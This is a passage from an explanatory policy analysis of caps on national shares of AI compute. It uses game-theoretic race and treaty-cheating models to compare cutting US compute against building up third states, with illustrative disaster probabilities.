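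The United States could meet a one-third cap by giving up most of its compute, or it could keep its chips while other countries added theirs. Armstrong and colleagues' model can roughly compare the two if governments know one another's capabilities. Suppose two states are racing with μ at 2 and *e* at 1, and a cap halves μ because it makes them more equal. The cap might also make them less hostile, since neither would expect to be left helpless if a rival succeeded.

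| Case | States racing | μ | *e* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| Cuts, same hostility | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Cuts, half the hostility | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Third state built up, same hostility | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Third state built up, half the hostility | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 53% |

Hostility would have to fall by half to offset the closer race with cuts, and by about 65 per cent with a third competitor. These numbers depend on invented values, but building up another state is worse than cuts in both comparisons, because it adds a competitor without making the existing ones safer.

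Aarne and Petrie's model has only two players. If there were a third state, one that cheated would face two rivals, so it would be less likely to win and have less reason to cheat. But there would be one more state that might cheat. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one did would rise from about 10 per cent with two states to about 14 per cent with three.

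Whether new chips create a competitor depends on who controls them. If American companies ran the data centres in the third state, that state might never start a programme of its own, but the cap would do little to reassure China. If the third state controlled its chips independently, China would be better protected against American dominance, but another government would be able to race. Spreading the new chips among a dozen countries would make it harder for any one of them to compete alone, though several could pool their chips.

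Cuts would improve other countries' relative position without giving them more chips. The European Union now has at most about a fifteenth as much compute as the United States. If the United States met a one-third cap by cuts alone, the European Union would have about a third as much. European governments that had seen no point in competing might reconsider. A limit on training would reduce this risk, because those governments could not use their improved position to build a more advanced model.

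### What the models leave out

Neither model includes compute directly. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so no team begins with a known sevenfold advantage. Halving μ is therefore only a rough way to represent a share cap. The teams in their model also choose their own level of safety, with no inspectors or laws to restrain them, and each team acts as a single decision-maker. A real state may have several companies racing one another, and a cap on the state's total compute might not slow them.

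Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that they treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat to human extinction, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than it is in the model. They also assume that any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, a government caught with a small secret data centre could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, though its rivals would wonder what else it was hiding.

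Both models also describe a single decision, while an agreement might have to last for decades. Suppose an American government thought it had a 60 per cent chance of winning if it broke the agreement, so that cheating was worth 0.81 in Aarne and Petrie's example. If AI then became good enough at research to push the feedback loop past its threshold, even a short head start could become decisive. If the government raised its estimate to 80 per cent as a result, cheating would be worth 1.08, even though no chips had moved and nobody had broken the rules.
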